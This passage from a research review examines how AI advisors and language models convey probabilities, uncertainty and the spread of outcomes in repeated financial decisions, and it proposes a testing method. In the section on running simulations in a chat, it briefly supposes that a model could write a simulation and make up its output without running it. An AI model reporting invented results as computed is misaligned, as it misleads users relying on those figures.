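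One cause of the gap is that people stop clicking early. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (Nie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people typically draw only 5 to 10 results from each option. In ten draws, a loss with a 10% chance never appears 35% of the time. But the gap persists even when experimenters ensure that everyone sees the rare event as often as its probability implies.

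Memory and attention may explain the rest of the difference. Bohren, Hascher and colleagues (2024), in *A Cognitive Foundation for Perceiving Uncertainty*, argue that people who see all outcomes at once pay too much attention to unlikely but striking ones, while people who see them in sequence are limited by what they can remember. Nie and colleagues found that people who had learned from draws estimated the odds more accurately as a count than as a percentage. So after a simulation, an advisor would do well to summarize the results as counts.

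### What a small sample leaves out

If users each draw 20 simulated outcomes, about 82% of them will never see an event that has a 1% chance, since 0.99²⁰ is 0.82. The other 18% will see it at least once, so it will look to them at least five times as common as it is. No user sees the right frequency after 20 draws, even though the average over all users is correct. A user would need 299 draws for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

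Small samples can also mislead users about common outcomes. If each user saw 20 draws from the advisor with a 60% success rate, about a quarter would see ten or fewer successes and might conclude that the advisor is no better than a coin toss.

A program can avoid this by dealing results from a shuffled deck with the right proportions, as Nie and colleagues did. In an advisor's simulation, however, the deck could distort the risk of streaks or the spread of outcomes. A deck of six successes and four failures can never produce five failures in a row. A deck of 60 successes and 40 failures produces such a streak about 45% of the time, close to the true 46%, but every pass through it ends with a gain of exactly £2,000, so the user sees no spread in the final gain.

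### Studies in which simulation helped

In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) asked when judgements based on experience are more accurate than judgements based on description. They call a description *transparent* if people understand it well, and experience *kind* if it represents the situation fairly. Their first experiment used seven well-known probability puzzles, including the Monty Hall problem, where a game-show contestant must decide whether to switch doors. Soyer reports in *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes* that participants with different amounts of statistical training answered with and without simulated outcomes. Even those with no training made accurate inferences after the simulation, and many preferred it. The same was true in a second experiment, where participants had to interpret a statistical analysis to make investment decisions.

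In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (2013), Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley applied the idea to savings. Participants divided money between a risky fund and a safe one after learning about the risk from numbers, random draws, a graph, or a "risk tool" that added random draws to a growing graph. Users of the tool put more into the risky fund, saw it as less risky, and felt better informed and more confident. They could stop drawing at any time and stopped after 14.5 draws on average. The tool then built up the full distribution, which limits the sampling error.

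In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) required 130 draws from each participant, which made sampling error less likely. In their main experiment, 105 students in Zurich each invested about 20 Swiss francs in one of five products. One had a guaranteed return, one followed a share index with no protection, and three lay in between. The students read a description of the index returns and chose a product. They then drew 30 results for the index and 20 for each product, and chose again.

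About half changed their minds. The new choice was riskier for 35% of the students and safer for 16%. Their estimates of the odds also changed:

| One-year result of the index | True chance | Median estimate after the description | Median estimate after 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23.3% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 20% | 9.4% | 10% | 5% |
| Gain of more than 10% | 50.2% | 23% | 30% |

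The simulation almost removed the exaggerated fear of a loss, which makes the move to riskier products look reasonable. But it also halved the median estimate of how often large losses occur, which had been nearly right before. Chance can't explain this, because a typical student would have drawn three large losses in 30 draws, or 10%. The students seem to have given large losses less weight than their share of the draws.

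To test whether people make bolder second choices simply because they have had longer to think, Bradbury and colleagues gave 48 other students the simulation first and the description afterwards. In this group, 19% moved to a riskier product and 25% to a safer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another version, 80 students saw a detailed bar chart with the original description. The simulation still led more of them to take more risk (38%) than less (11%) and improved their estimates of the odds, but it no longer made them feel better informed.

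### Studies in which it did not

The largest test of the risk tool found no benefit. In the four studies of *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff, 2024), 3,804 people in the UK divided a portfolio between a stock and a safe deposit in each of 20 periods. In the first study, the stock returned an average of 2.16% a quarter and the deposit 0.83%. Participants put 53% of their money into the stock after using the risk tool, 51% after a written description, and about 52% with no tool. Later studies with clearer instructions or higher pay still found no effect. The tools also made no difference to the first investment, the closest comparison with the 2013 experiments.

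In the second study, the stock had a 2% chance each quarter of losing about 70% of its value, which made the deposit the better choice on average. People who read the description put 47% into the stock, compared with 56% for those who used the risk tool. Lejarraga and colleagues conclude that the description was better at revealing the rare loss. But the description also gave the stock's average return (0.72%), which already included the crashes, so readers could see that it was lower than the deposit's 0.83% without considering the rare loss. Someone who drew 20 results would have a 67% chance of seeing no crash, in which case the stock would seem to earn more than twice as much as the deposit.

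Even when a simulation changes someone's first choice, the effect may fade. In *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2017) concluded that risk simulations seem to change how people perceive risk in the short term but not how they invest over longer periods.

Results in health are similar. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) reviewed 24 studies of animated or interactive graphics. Some of the graphics simulated experience, such as a spinner that patients could turn repeatedly to see whether a treatment helped, did nothing or caused side effects. These simulations did not improve knowledge, recall or perception of risk compared with static graphics. Some did better than numbers alone, but a static picture might have done just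 as well. Icon arrays with moving symbols, meant to show that who is affected is random, also did no better than static graphics, and in one study people performed worse with them.

In *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids*, Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues (2021) taught 300 German pharmacists about long-term opioid treatment for chronic pain not caused by cancer. A randomly assigned half got a *fact box*, a table of benefits and harms per 100 patients. The others got an interactive simulation of how these benefits and harms develop over time.

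| Outcome | Correct number per 100 patients | Average estimate after the fact box | Average estimate after the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less pain | 41 | 67 | 73 |
| Nausea, constipation or vomiting | 65 | 49 | 45 |

Both groups had started further from the truth, at about 84 for pain relief and 38 to 40 for the side effects. The two formats did not differ significantly on the four other outcomes.

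Nine months later, the simulation group reported recommending three of four alternative treatments more often than before the trial, by one to two patients in 100. The fact-box group reported recommending one treatment more often and one less often. This is weak evidence that simulation changes behaviour, because the pharmacists reported their own behaviour, only 133 of them took part in the follow-up, and the two groups did not differ in how often they recommended any of the treatments. The trial is also a weak test of repeated draws, since only two of the 150 pharmacists ran the simulation more than once.

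### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the tasks differed. The pharmacists had to report numbers printed in the fact box, so a simulation could only make those numbers harder to find. Hogarth and Soyer's puzzles required people to combine several probabilities, which the simulation did for them. If a user only wants to know that a recommendation succeeds 60% of the time, simulating outcomes replaces an exact figure with a noisy one. Working out the chance of five failures in a row in 100 recommendations is closer to the puzzles.

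In the health studies, simulation looked better when compared with numbers alone than with a static picture. Bradbury and colleagues' bar chart experiment suggests that simulated draws can add something to a picture, but the students saw the draws after the chart, so they had more information and more time than a chart alone would have given them.

Neither explanation fits Lejarraga and colleagues' results. They asked participants how often £100 invested in the stock would be worth less than £100 after five years, which depends on how the quarterly returns compound. If those returns are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the answer in the first study is about 12 in 100. The average estimate was 38 to 40 in 100 with every tool, so people didn't learn from any of them how quarterly returns combine.

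The period the tools covered may be one reason. In the second study, the description gave a range of £97.35 to £105.29 for 70 out of 100 cases when a user split £100 equally between the two options. That range fits one quarter's result but is far too narrow for 20 quarters. If the simulations also showed one quarter at a time, participants practised on single results and then had to answer a question about a long series without any help adding up the quarters.

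Lejarraga and colleagues suggest another possibility, that simulation may help with a one-off decision but not when people know they will make several decisions and see the results. If so, simulation would be less useful for an advisor whose users come back repeatedly.

### Simulating whole series

The advisor can avoid the mismatch by making each draw a series of 100 recommendations rather than one. Twenty single draws give the user only a 10% chance of seeing five failures in a row and don't show a final result after 100 recommendations. With 20 simulated series, the user sees 2,000 recommendations, grouped so that each series shows its losing streaks and final result.

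The table gives the chance that a user sees each event at least once, assuming a firm 60% rate, independent results and a £100 stake.

| Event within a series of 100 | True chance per series | Seen at least once in 20 series | Seen at least once in 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more failures in a row | 46% | almost certain | almost certain |
| At least £500 below the start at some point | 13% | 94% | almost certain |
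| Eight or more failures in a row | 3.6% | 52% | 98% |
| Overall loss | 1.7% | 29% | 82% |

Twenty series are therefore enough to show that losing streaks are normal, since between 5 and 13 of them will usually contain one. They are too few to show the risk of an overall loss, because 71% of users would see no series that ends in one. People also tend to underweight rare events that they do see, so the advisor should print the risk of an overall loss next to the simulation, as "17 in 1,000".

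A hundred results per series would be tedious to read. The advisor could summarise each series in a line, such as "Ended £1,800 up; longest losing streak six; lowest point £300 below the start". Or it could reveal one series slowly and let the user stop at any point. A user who wants to quit after the fifth failure has learned something about their own tolerance that they would not have learned from a chart, and could ask for a smaller stake before risking any money. *Communicating Risks More Comprehensively Using Simulated Experience* argues that simulation can convey aspects of a risk that the usual emphasis on probability leaves out.

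These benefits are plausible but unproven. The investment experiments measured how people estimated returns and how much risk they chose to take. None tested whether people who had watched simulated losing streaks kept to a sensible stake during a real one.

### Running a simulation in a chat

*Communicating forecasts* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2015) recommends that forecasters give decision-makers a simulation model, so that they can experience how often each outcome occurs. A chat assistant that can write and run code could build one during the conversation. It would ask for the stake and the number of recommendations, simulate perhaps 10,000 series, and record the final result, the lowest point and the longest losing streak of each. It could then show the user 20 of these series, which the program should choose at random because an assistant that picks "interesting" examples will misrepresent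 the distribution.

With 10,000 simulated series, the estimated chance of an overall loss will usually fall between 1.4% and 1.9%, and the estimated chance of a five-failure streak will usually be within one percentage point of 46%. Both chances can also be calculated exactly, so the assistant can check its program against the exact values before adding complications that have no simple formula, such as a user who stops after losing £800.

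Uncertainty about the success rate is easy to simulate incorrectly. If the rate is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, the program must pick one rate at the start of each series and keep it for all 100 recommendations. If it picks again before every recommendation, the simulated chance of an overall loss is 1.7% instead of 23%. Both programs have an average success rate of 60%, so a user who checks only that figure won't notice the mistake.

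The assistant must also run the code. In the football-betting benchmark described earlier, one model wrote a correct function for setting stakes but never called it. A model could likewise write a simulation and make up its output.

An assistant without access to code might type out a "random" series instead. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a set of probabilities that it calculates from the text so far. If it gave "success" a probability of exactly 60% every time and chose accordingly, the typed series would be a valid simulation. There are several reasons to doubt that it would:

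- **The model sees its earlier results.** It may try to balance them, as people do when they write down a random sequence with too few long streaks. It learned from text that people wrote.
- **The software may change the probabilities.** Many systems use a setting called *temperature*, and values below 1 favour the likelier word. At 0.5, a 60% probability of "success" becomes 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, and the average gain over 100 recommendations rises from £2,000 to about £3,850. At 0, every recommendation succeeds.
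- **Users can't check a single series by looking at it.** Results that differ from 60 successes are normal, so only many series together would reveal a bias.

A developer can test this by asking the model to type out 50 series of 100 recommendations. Five or more failures in a row should appear in 23 of the series, give or take seven. If they appear in only a handful, the typed series leave out losing streaks that the simulation was meant to show. An assistant that fails the test and can't run code would serve the user better by stating the calculated figures.

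## How language models state risk in their advice

An assistant that has calculated a risk correctly may still describe it with a word such as "likely" instead of the number, which can hide large differences in outcomes over a series of recommendations. In the US directive for intelligence analysts, "likely" covers anything from 55% to 80%. If a user stakes £100 at even odds on each of 100 independent recommendations, a 55% success rate gives an expected gain of £1,000, a 13% chance of an overall loss and a 65% chance of at least five failures in a row. At 80%, the expected gain is £6,000, an overall loss is almost impossible, and the chance of such a losing streak is 2.4%.

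### Words for probabilities

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions of probability, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each answered ten times per expression. The researchers compared the answers with human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 earlier studies.

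The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers for the other expressions were generally higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People disagree about this word, some placing it near zero and others near 50. An advisor that calls an overall loss "possible" could therefore leave one user expecting even odds of a loss and another expecting almost no risk.

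The probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%. The average person therefore thinks success is 15 points more probable when an advisor says that failure is unlikely than when it says that success is likely. For the models, the two probabilities add up to about 96%, so the two statements differ by only about 4 points.

Petridis and colleagues conclude that when a model writes "unlikely", readers will picture a lower chance than the model's own estimate, which would falsely reassure them if the event is a loss. They also suspect that the gap is wider for negative words than for positive words, but the difference was only about two points and they treat it as unproven. Their conclusion depends on a model using the same scale to choose words as to interpret them.

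They tested that assumption by giving a model a number and asking for a word or phrase to describe it, then separately asking what number the phrase stands for. Each model did this 150 times, and the table shows the average distance between the first and second numbers for some of the models.

| Model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
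| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

The last two, and two other small models, did worse than a model that always answered "50", which would have an average error of 25 points. Even an error of five points is costly for someone who follows advice repeatedly. If a 60% chance is put into words and read back as 55%, the Kelly fraction falls from 20% of the user's wealth to 10%.

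Asking the models to explain their numbers made most of them answer more consistently, but it didn't bring their numbers closer to people's. It also created new errors. When asked to explain its number for "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave 50 and at least once gave 90.

### Words for uncertainty

Someone who follows advice many times also needs to know how certain the probability is. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether nine models can express this certainty in words. They gave each model 100 estimates of the probability of one event, as if a forecasting program had produced them. The event was a flood, a cancer, an allergic reaction to a drug, a winning bet, a good restaurant or a sighting of the northern lights. The estimates were close together in some cases and more scattered in others.

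The model then had to choose one of seven phrases for likelihood, such as "very unlikely", and one of seven for uncertainty, such as "highly certain". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored how well the order of the phrases matched the order of the underlying numbers, with 1 as the best score. They call this calibration, although it doesn't involve checking how often the events happen.

GPT-5.4, the strongest of the nine models tested, scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty. No model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. Most models chose phrases fairly consistently, and GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrases for the same estimates. But all nine mostly picked middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the estimates.

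The researchers next gave the models the central value and firmness of each set of estimates instead of having the models calculate them, but the scores did not improve. The models therefore seem to have trouble matching a known quantity to a phrase, not calculating the statistics.

The low scores are partly due to how the researchers measured firmness. They used a *prior sample size*, roughly the number of past cases behind the forecast, which ranged from 50 to 950. At any given sample size, estimates near 5% or 95% lie closer together than estimates near 50%, so a model that described the scatter of the 100 numbers it was given would score lower. When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

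When a user follows 100 recommendations from an advisor whose success rate is based on about 50 past cases, the standard deviation of the final result is about 70% larger than if the rate were known exactly. With 950 cases, it is only about 5% larger. If a model calls both rates "somewhat certain", the user cannot tell which is more reliable.

All nine models tended to choose likelihood phrases that were too strong, judged by the values experts attach to those phrases, though GPT-5.4's average bias was close to zero. This suggests the opposite of the prediction that readers will infer too low a chance. The tasks differed, and most of the models were small, so it is unclear whether a chatbot's wording will lead a typical user to overestimate or underestimate the chance. Stating the probability as a number avoids this ambiguity.

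Choosing from a fixed list is also much simpler than writing a full reply. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues leave several parts of risk communication to later work, including whether models "acknowledge alternative outcomes".

### How the wording of a question changes the advice

Users often supply the probability themselves and ask what to do. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether a model's advice depends on the user's wording. Their benchmark, FrameBench-HPS, contains 240 decisions about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each decision appears with four chances of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), each in three wordings, which makes 2,880 questions.

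In one finance question, the user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain wording gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance of not getting one. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and explain briefly.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but only 0.6% switched between "yes" and "no". In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" to the gain wording and "no" to the loss wording. The share of changed recommendations ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 33% for GPT-5.

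The explanations also changed with the wording. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording each answer came from, and judged that the answers to the loss wording presented the action as riskier. The gap was modest, at 3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale. A user who thinks in terms of failures will thus tend to get more discouraging advice than one who thinks in terms of successes, even with the same prospects.

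Some of this could be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Zhang and colleagues checked this with three of the models and 32 of the decisions, rewritten in a conversational style. Repeating an identical question changed the recommendation 7.1% of the time, far less often than switching between gain and loss. They also tried two remedies:

| What the model received | Recommendation differed between gain and loss |
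|---|---|
| The conversational question | 34.2% |
| The question with an instruction to disregard positive or negative phrasing | 22.8% |
| The question with both probabilities stated in a standard sentence | 6.7% |

The standard sentence gives the chance that the action will lead to a good outcome and the chance that it won't, such as 60% and 40%. This makes the gain and loss questions identical, so the remaining 6.7% is about what repeating the same question produces. Software can therefore remove the problem by rewriting the question before the model answers it, which is more reliable than telling the model to be careful. The result isn't evidence that the models became better at correcting for one-sided wording.

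Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice can still be bad. The startup question doesn't say what success would pay. Suppose that failure loses the whole $8,000 and that the user wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible. If success doubles the money invested, the right stake at 60% is $4,000, so investing $8,000 is a mistake. If success triples it, the right stake is $8,000. A consistent "yes" or "no" across all wordings therefore depends on a payoff that the user never gave. "Uncertain" may be the best of the three answers, followed by a question about the payoff.

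### A model's doubt and the spread of outcomes

Researchers have also studied whether models can express more than a single answer with a single confidence. Most of this work concerns a model's doubt about its own answer, which is different from the spread of real-world outcomes. An advisor that answers "60%" every time someone asks for its success rate shows no doubt about that rate, but a user who follows its next 100 recommendations could still end up with a gain or a loss.

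If the advisor instead answers "50%" half the time and "70%" the other half, the variation reflects uncertainty about the rate. As earlier sections showed, this uncertainty widens the distribution of outcomes but can't replace it.

Researchers disagree on how to measure such doubt. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed an event's probability to either 0 or 100% but does not know which. Its lack of knowledge is at the maximum under some definitions, because the two probabilities are as far apart as possible, and close to zero under others, because only two possibilities remain. If the event is the success of a recommendation, the user mainly needs to hear that either all such recommendations will succeed or all will fail.

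Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) test in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* whether models can describe the range of answers they might give. In their example, a model usually names Paris as the main city of France but sometimes names Toulouse or Marseille. A faithful summary would mention all three cities and how sure the model is of Paris.

Their metric, SelfReflect, grades such summaries in three steps:

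1. The researchers draw 50 answers to the same question from the model.
2. They take a further answer from the model, hide one word, and ask a second model to guess it. The second model guesses once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading only the summary.
3. The closer the two sets of guesses are, the better the summary preserves the information in the 50 answers.

Kirchhof and his co-workers applied the metric to 20 open models, including four trained to reason at length. Overall, directly asking a model to summarise everything it might answer worked no better than taking its single most likely answer. When Qwen2.5 72B thought through the options first, its summaries expressed needless doubt for 36% of all questions, offering alternatives even though its sampled answers agreed. Nearly every model gave better summaries when it first produced 10 or 20 separate answers and then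 summarised them, although this took about three times as long as giving a single answer.

An assistant could estimate its own success rate 20 separate times and report how far apart the estimates are. But the estimates might agree closely and all be wrong, because they come from the same model and the same evidence.

Models can also state a probability for each possible answer. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) had models list every answer they considered possible and divide 100% among them, with a "None of the above" entry when there were too many to list. The table shows GPT-4.1's *expected calibration error*, the average gap between its stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

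| What GPT-4.1 had to state | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| One answer and its confidence | 26 points | 28 points |
| Two answers, each with a confidence | 18 points | 19 points |
| All possible answers, adding up to 100% | 14 points | 10 points |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. Much of the improvement came from requiring a total of 100%, since the error on multiple-choice questions rose from 14 points to 22 without that requirement. Considering the alternatives seems to reduce overconfidence in the first answer.

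An advisor could use the same format for final results, giving the chance of an overall loss, of a small gain and so on, with the chances totaling 100%. But Wang and colleagues' questions each had one correct answer. A list of possible gains and losses is harder to get right because a model would have to work out how 100 results combine, which the experiment didn't test.

Numerical forecasts are closer to what an investor needs. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave the model Llama-2-7B a series of numbers to continue. Measuring how widely the model's predictions vary normally requires asking it for the next number many times. The researchers instead trained a small program to estimate the *quantiles* of those predictions, such as the value that 5% of them fall below, from the model's internal activity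 before it wrote anything.

On artificial data, ranges meant to contain 90% of the model's predictions contained about 91%. On real series, such as passenger numbers, they contained 88.5% when the program had trained on data from the same collections, 82% when it had not seen that kind of series, and 68% when it had trained only on artificial data.

These percentages come from comparing the ranges with the model's own predictions, not with what happened next. If the model is overconfident, the ranges will be too. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. It covers only the next number in the series, and Piskorz and colleagues leave longer forecasts to future work. For a user with limited savings, the spread after one step is a poor guide to the lowest point over the next 100 steps.

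### Financial advice from chatbots

Studies of financial advice come closer to real use, because the models answer the kind of question that people ask. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 US adults write requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated the lives, from age 22, of people who follow the advice of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

For each year of a simulated life, the program picked a request from a respondent with a similar age, income and job situation, and replaced the figures with the simulated person's own. The model wrote its advice, and a second query converted this advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. Random changes in income, employment and asset prices then determined the person's finances a year later.

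Most respondents would move closer to what economic theory recommends if they followed the models' advice. More than 99% of the simulated people owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and nearly everyone over 30 had a sizeable reserve. But the models relied on simple rules of thumb, and their advice led people who lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply even if they had savings.

The advice also depended on who asked. Requests written by men, by people who know more about finance and by people who had already used AI for financial advice each led to about 5% more wealth at retirement. MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the researchers work, estimates that the differences in investment advice would leave women and people who know less about finance with about $50,000 less by age 60. By adding randomly chosen gender labels to the requests, the researchers attributed about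 two thirds of the gender gap in recommended shareholdings to what men and women wrote, and one third to the label alone.

In this simulation, the researchers can see thousands of possible lives, but each user receives one answer at a time. The model has no memory of its earlier advice, and only the person's current circumstances, such as income and holdings, carry over from year to year. It could therefore receive the same information about someone whose investments have just halved as about someone who never had more. Without that history, it can't tell a user whether the losses so far are within the normal range for its advice.

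*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) compares GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose a portfolio for 1,000 invented investors, five times per investor, from options with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. The investor's risk tolerance and time horizon influenced all three models' choices most, but the models differed significantly in how much risk they recommended to identical investors. The researchers analysed only the first 11 characters of each answer, enough to read "Portfolio A", so the 15,000 answers show which portfolios the models chose but not how they would describe the risks.

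Better arithmetic alone may not make financial advice safer. Gies Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) sums up a comparison of two older versions of ChatGPT as "better math, same financial risks".

Chatbots can agree on advice without explaining its risk. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study that put the same three questions to seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their advice on emergency savings varied, and ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek suggested larger reserves for women and African Americans. But all seven recommended that a retired couple withdraw 4% of their savings a year, in line with traditional advice.

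A withdrawal rate is an example of a single number that leaves out the order of gains and losses. Suppose a couple retires with $500,000 and takes out $20,000 at the start of each year. Over ten years, their investments rise by 20% in five of the years and fall by 10% in the other five. If the good years come first, they end with about $555,000. If the bad years come first, they end with about $373,000, because they have to sell investments while prices are low and have less left to grow when prices recover. Without withdrawals, the order would make no difference.

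There seems to be no published count of how often chatbots' financial answers give a range of results, describe a bad case or warn of losing streaks, though a less prominent study may contain one. Choukhmane and colleagues describe the text of the advice as well as the amounts, but their main findings concern the amounts. The other two studies also focus on which portfolio, reserve or withdrawal rate a model recommends.

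## Testing whether a model's answer conveys the spread of outcomes

Researchers have measured which portfolios chatbots recommend, but apparently not whether users who read the advice would know how much the outcome could vary. Much of what is needed to test this already exists, including statisticians' formulas for grading probability statements and computer scientists' studies of what readers learn from a model's text. The questions, the list of figures to look for and the combination of the steps below are new proposals.

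1. Write advice questions with a known outcome distribution.
2. Extract the figures and assumptions from each answer and check them.
3. Grade the figures with proper scoring rules.
4. Have people read the answer, estimate the chance of a loss and choose a stake.
5. Repeat the questions in equivalent wordings.

### Questions with a known distribution

The true distribution of outcomes for a real investment is unknown, so a model's answer can't be checked against it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues solved a similar problem by generating forecasts from known distributions, with ten levels of likelihood and ten of firmness, but their models only chose phrases rather than writing advice. The football-betting benchmark by Grady and colleagues tests how well models choose their own stakes, but not how they describe the risks to a user.

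A basic question could read: "An advisor's recommendations have succeeded 60% of the time over many thousands of cases, and one result doesn't affect the next. I have £3,000 and would win or lose £100 on each. Should I follow the next 100?" The tester then varies four features:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Number of recommendations | 10 or 100 |
| Stake on each | £100, £300 or £600 |
| Results | independent, or failures tend to follow failures |
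| Success rate | known to be 60%, or equally likely to be 50% or 70% |

This gives 24 combinations. Setting each one in six contexts, such as investments, crop treatments and sales calls, makes 144 questions. A short program can calculate or simulate the correct answers to all of them. At £600 a time, the program has to end a series when the £3,000 runs out.

The test also needs one-off questions, such as whether to follow a single £100 recommendation. For these, the 60% probability and the payoffs describe the whole distribution, so a paragraph on losing streaks is unnecessary. Without such questions, a model could score well by attaching the same block of statistics to every reply.

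A third group of questions should leave out a fact, such as whether the results are independent. A good answer then states an assumption, gives figures for more than one case or asks the user for the missing fact. A model that assumes independence without saying so gets the same figures as before, but the question no longer gives enough information to justify them.

### Extracting what the answer states

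For each answer, a person or a model fills in a form with the stated probability of success, any range given for the final result and that range's probability, the chance of an overall loss, the likely longest losing streak and the assumptions. "Not stated" is a valid entry. Filling in the form involves copying figures without judging whether the answer is good, which makes errors easier to find. If someone checks 200 completed forms and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1.5%.

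A program then compares the entries with the correct values. For the basic question, "four or five" is correct for the likely longest streak and "about 2 in 100" for the chance of an overall loss. If an answer says only that a loss is "unlikely", the form records that word, because converting it to a number would add the tester's interpretation. Readers can supply the number in the fourth step.

### Scoring the figures

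Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the forecaster as someone who pays a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what happens. The rule is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state what they really believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the first such rule in 1950. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

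Brier score = (p − y)²

A 60% forecast scores 0.16 after a success and 0.36 after a failure. If the true rate is 60%, the average score is 0.24, and no other stated probability gives a lower average.

That average is 0.24 whether the results are independent, the rate is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, or all 100 recommendations are bets on the same event. The chance of an overall loss is 1.7% in the first case, 23% in the second and 40% in the third. Calibration doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it is also measured one result at a time, and a larger test sample doesn't help.

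In *The Neural Testbed*, for example, the seven prediction methods had nearly the same calibration errors, between 0.078 and 0.085, although their joint predictions differed clearly. The methods' performance in a sequence of decisions correlated with the quality of their joint predictions, but not significantly with the quality of their single predictions.

Training has the same limit. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes models trained with the Brier score as a reward, one of which matched the reported accuracy of larger models and was better calibrated. Such training should make a model's stated probabilities, such as a 60% chance, more accurate, but it doesn't directly reward a correct spread of outcomes.

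To grade a range, the tester needs its two ends, l and u, and the share α of results that should fall outside it. For an 80% range, α is 0.2. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the standard formula:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the range)

The first term penalises width and the second penalises misses. For the basic question, the best 80% range runs from a gain of £800 to a gain of £3,200. If the series ends £1,400 up, the score is the width, £2,400. If it ends £400 up, the result is £400 below the range and the score is £2,400 + 10 × £400 = £6,400. Averaged over all possible results, this range scores about £3,430. A narrower range of £1,800 to £2,200 scores £6,360 on average, because only 24% of series end inside it, and a uselessly wide range from −£10,000 to £10,000 scores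 £20,000.

The formula assumes a central range, with equal chances of a result above or below it. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) supports using the formula for central ranges but warns that ranges can behave oddly when only a few results are possible. A single £100 recommendation is an extreme case, since its central 80% range runs from −£100 to £100 and contains every result. The paper also finds that, for many realistic distributions, no suitable scoring rule exists for the narrowest range containing 80% of results. The question should therefore ask for a central range, or the tester should treat the answer's range as one.

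The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, grades a whole distribution. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the stated distribution and y is the actual result,

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

The first part of the CRPS measures how far the stated distribution is from the result. The second part lowers the score, which is an improvement, when the stated distribution is more spread out. Suppose an answer correctly gives a recommendation a 60% chance of winning £100 and a 40% chance of losing £100, and the recommendation wins. A draw from the stated distribution is on average £80 away from the £100 gain, and two draws are on average £96 apart. Half of that £96 is subtracted, so the score is £80 − £48 = £32. An answer that predicts a gain of exactly £20 scores £80, which is worse. For a single predicted number, the CRPS is the size of the error, so advice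 with no spread can be compared with advice that has one.

The CRPS is also the Brier score added up over every threshold. In this example, for any amount between −£100 and £100, the stated chance that the result is below that amount is 40%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.16 after a success, and 0.16 times the £200 distance is again £32.

*When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) applies both the interval score and the CRPS to the gains and losses of financial portfolios. For the 60% advisor, the true distribution over 100 recommendations has an average CRPS of about £550, compared with £780 for a single prediction of £2,000. Too much spread also worsens the score. If the rate is known to be 60%, a distribution that treats 50% and 70% as equally likely rates scores about £820, which is worse than giving no spread.

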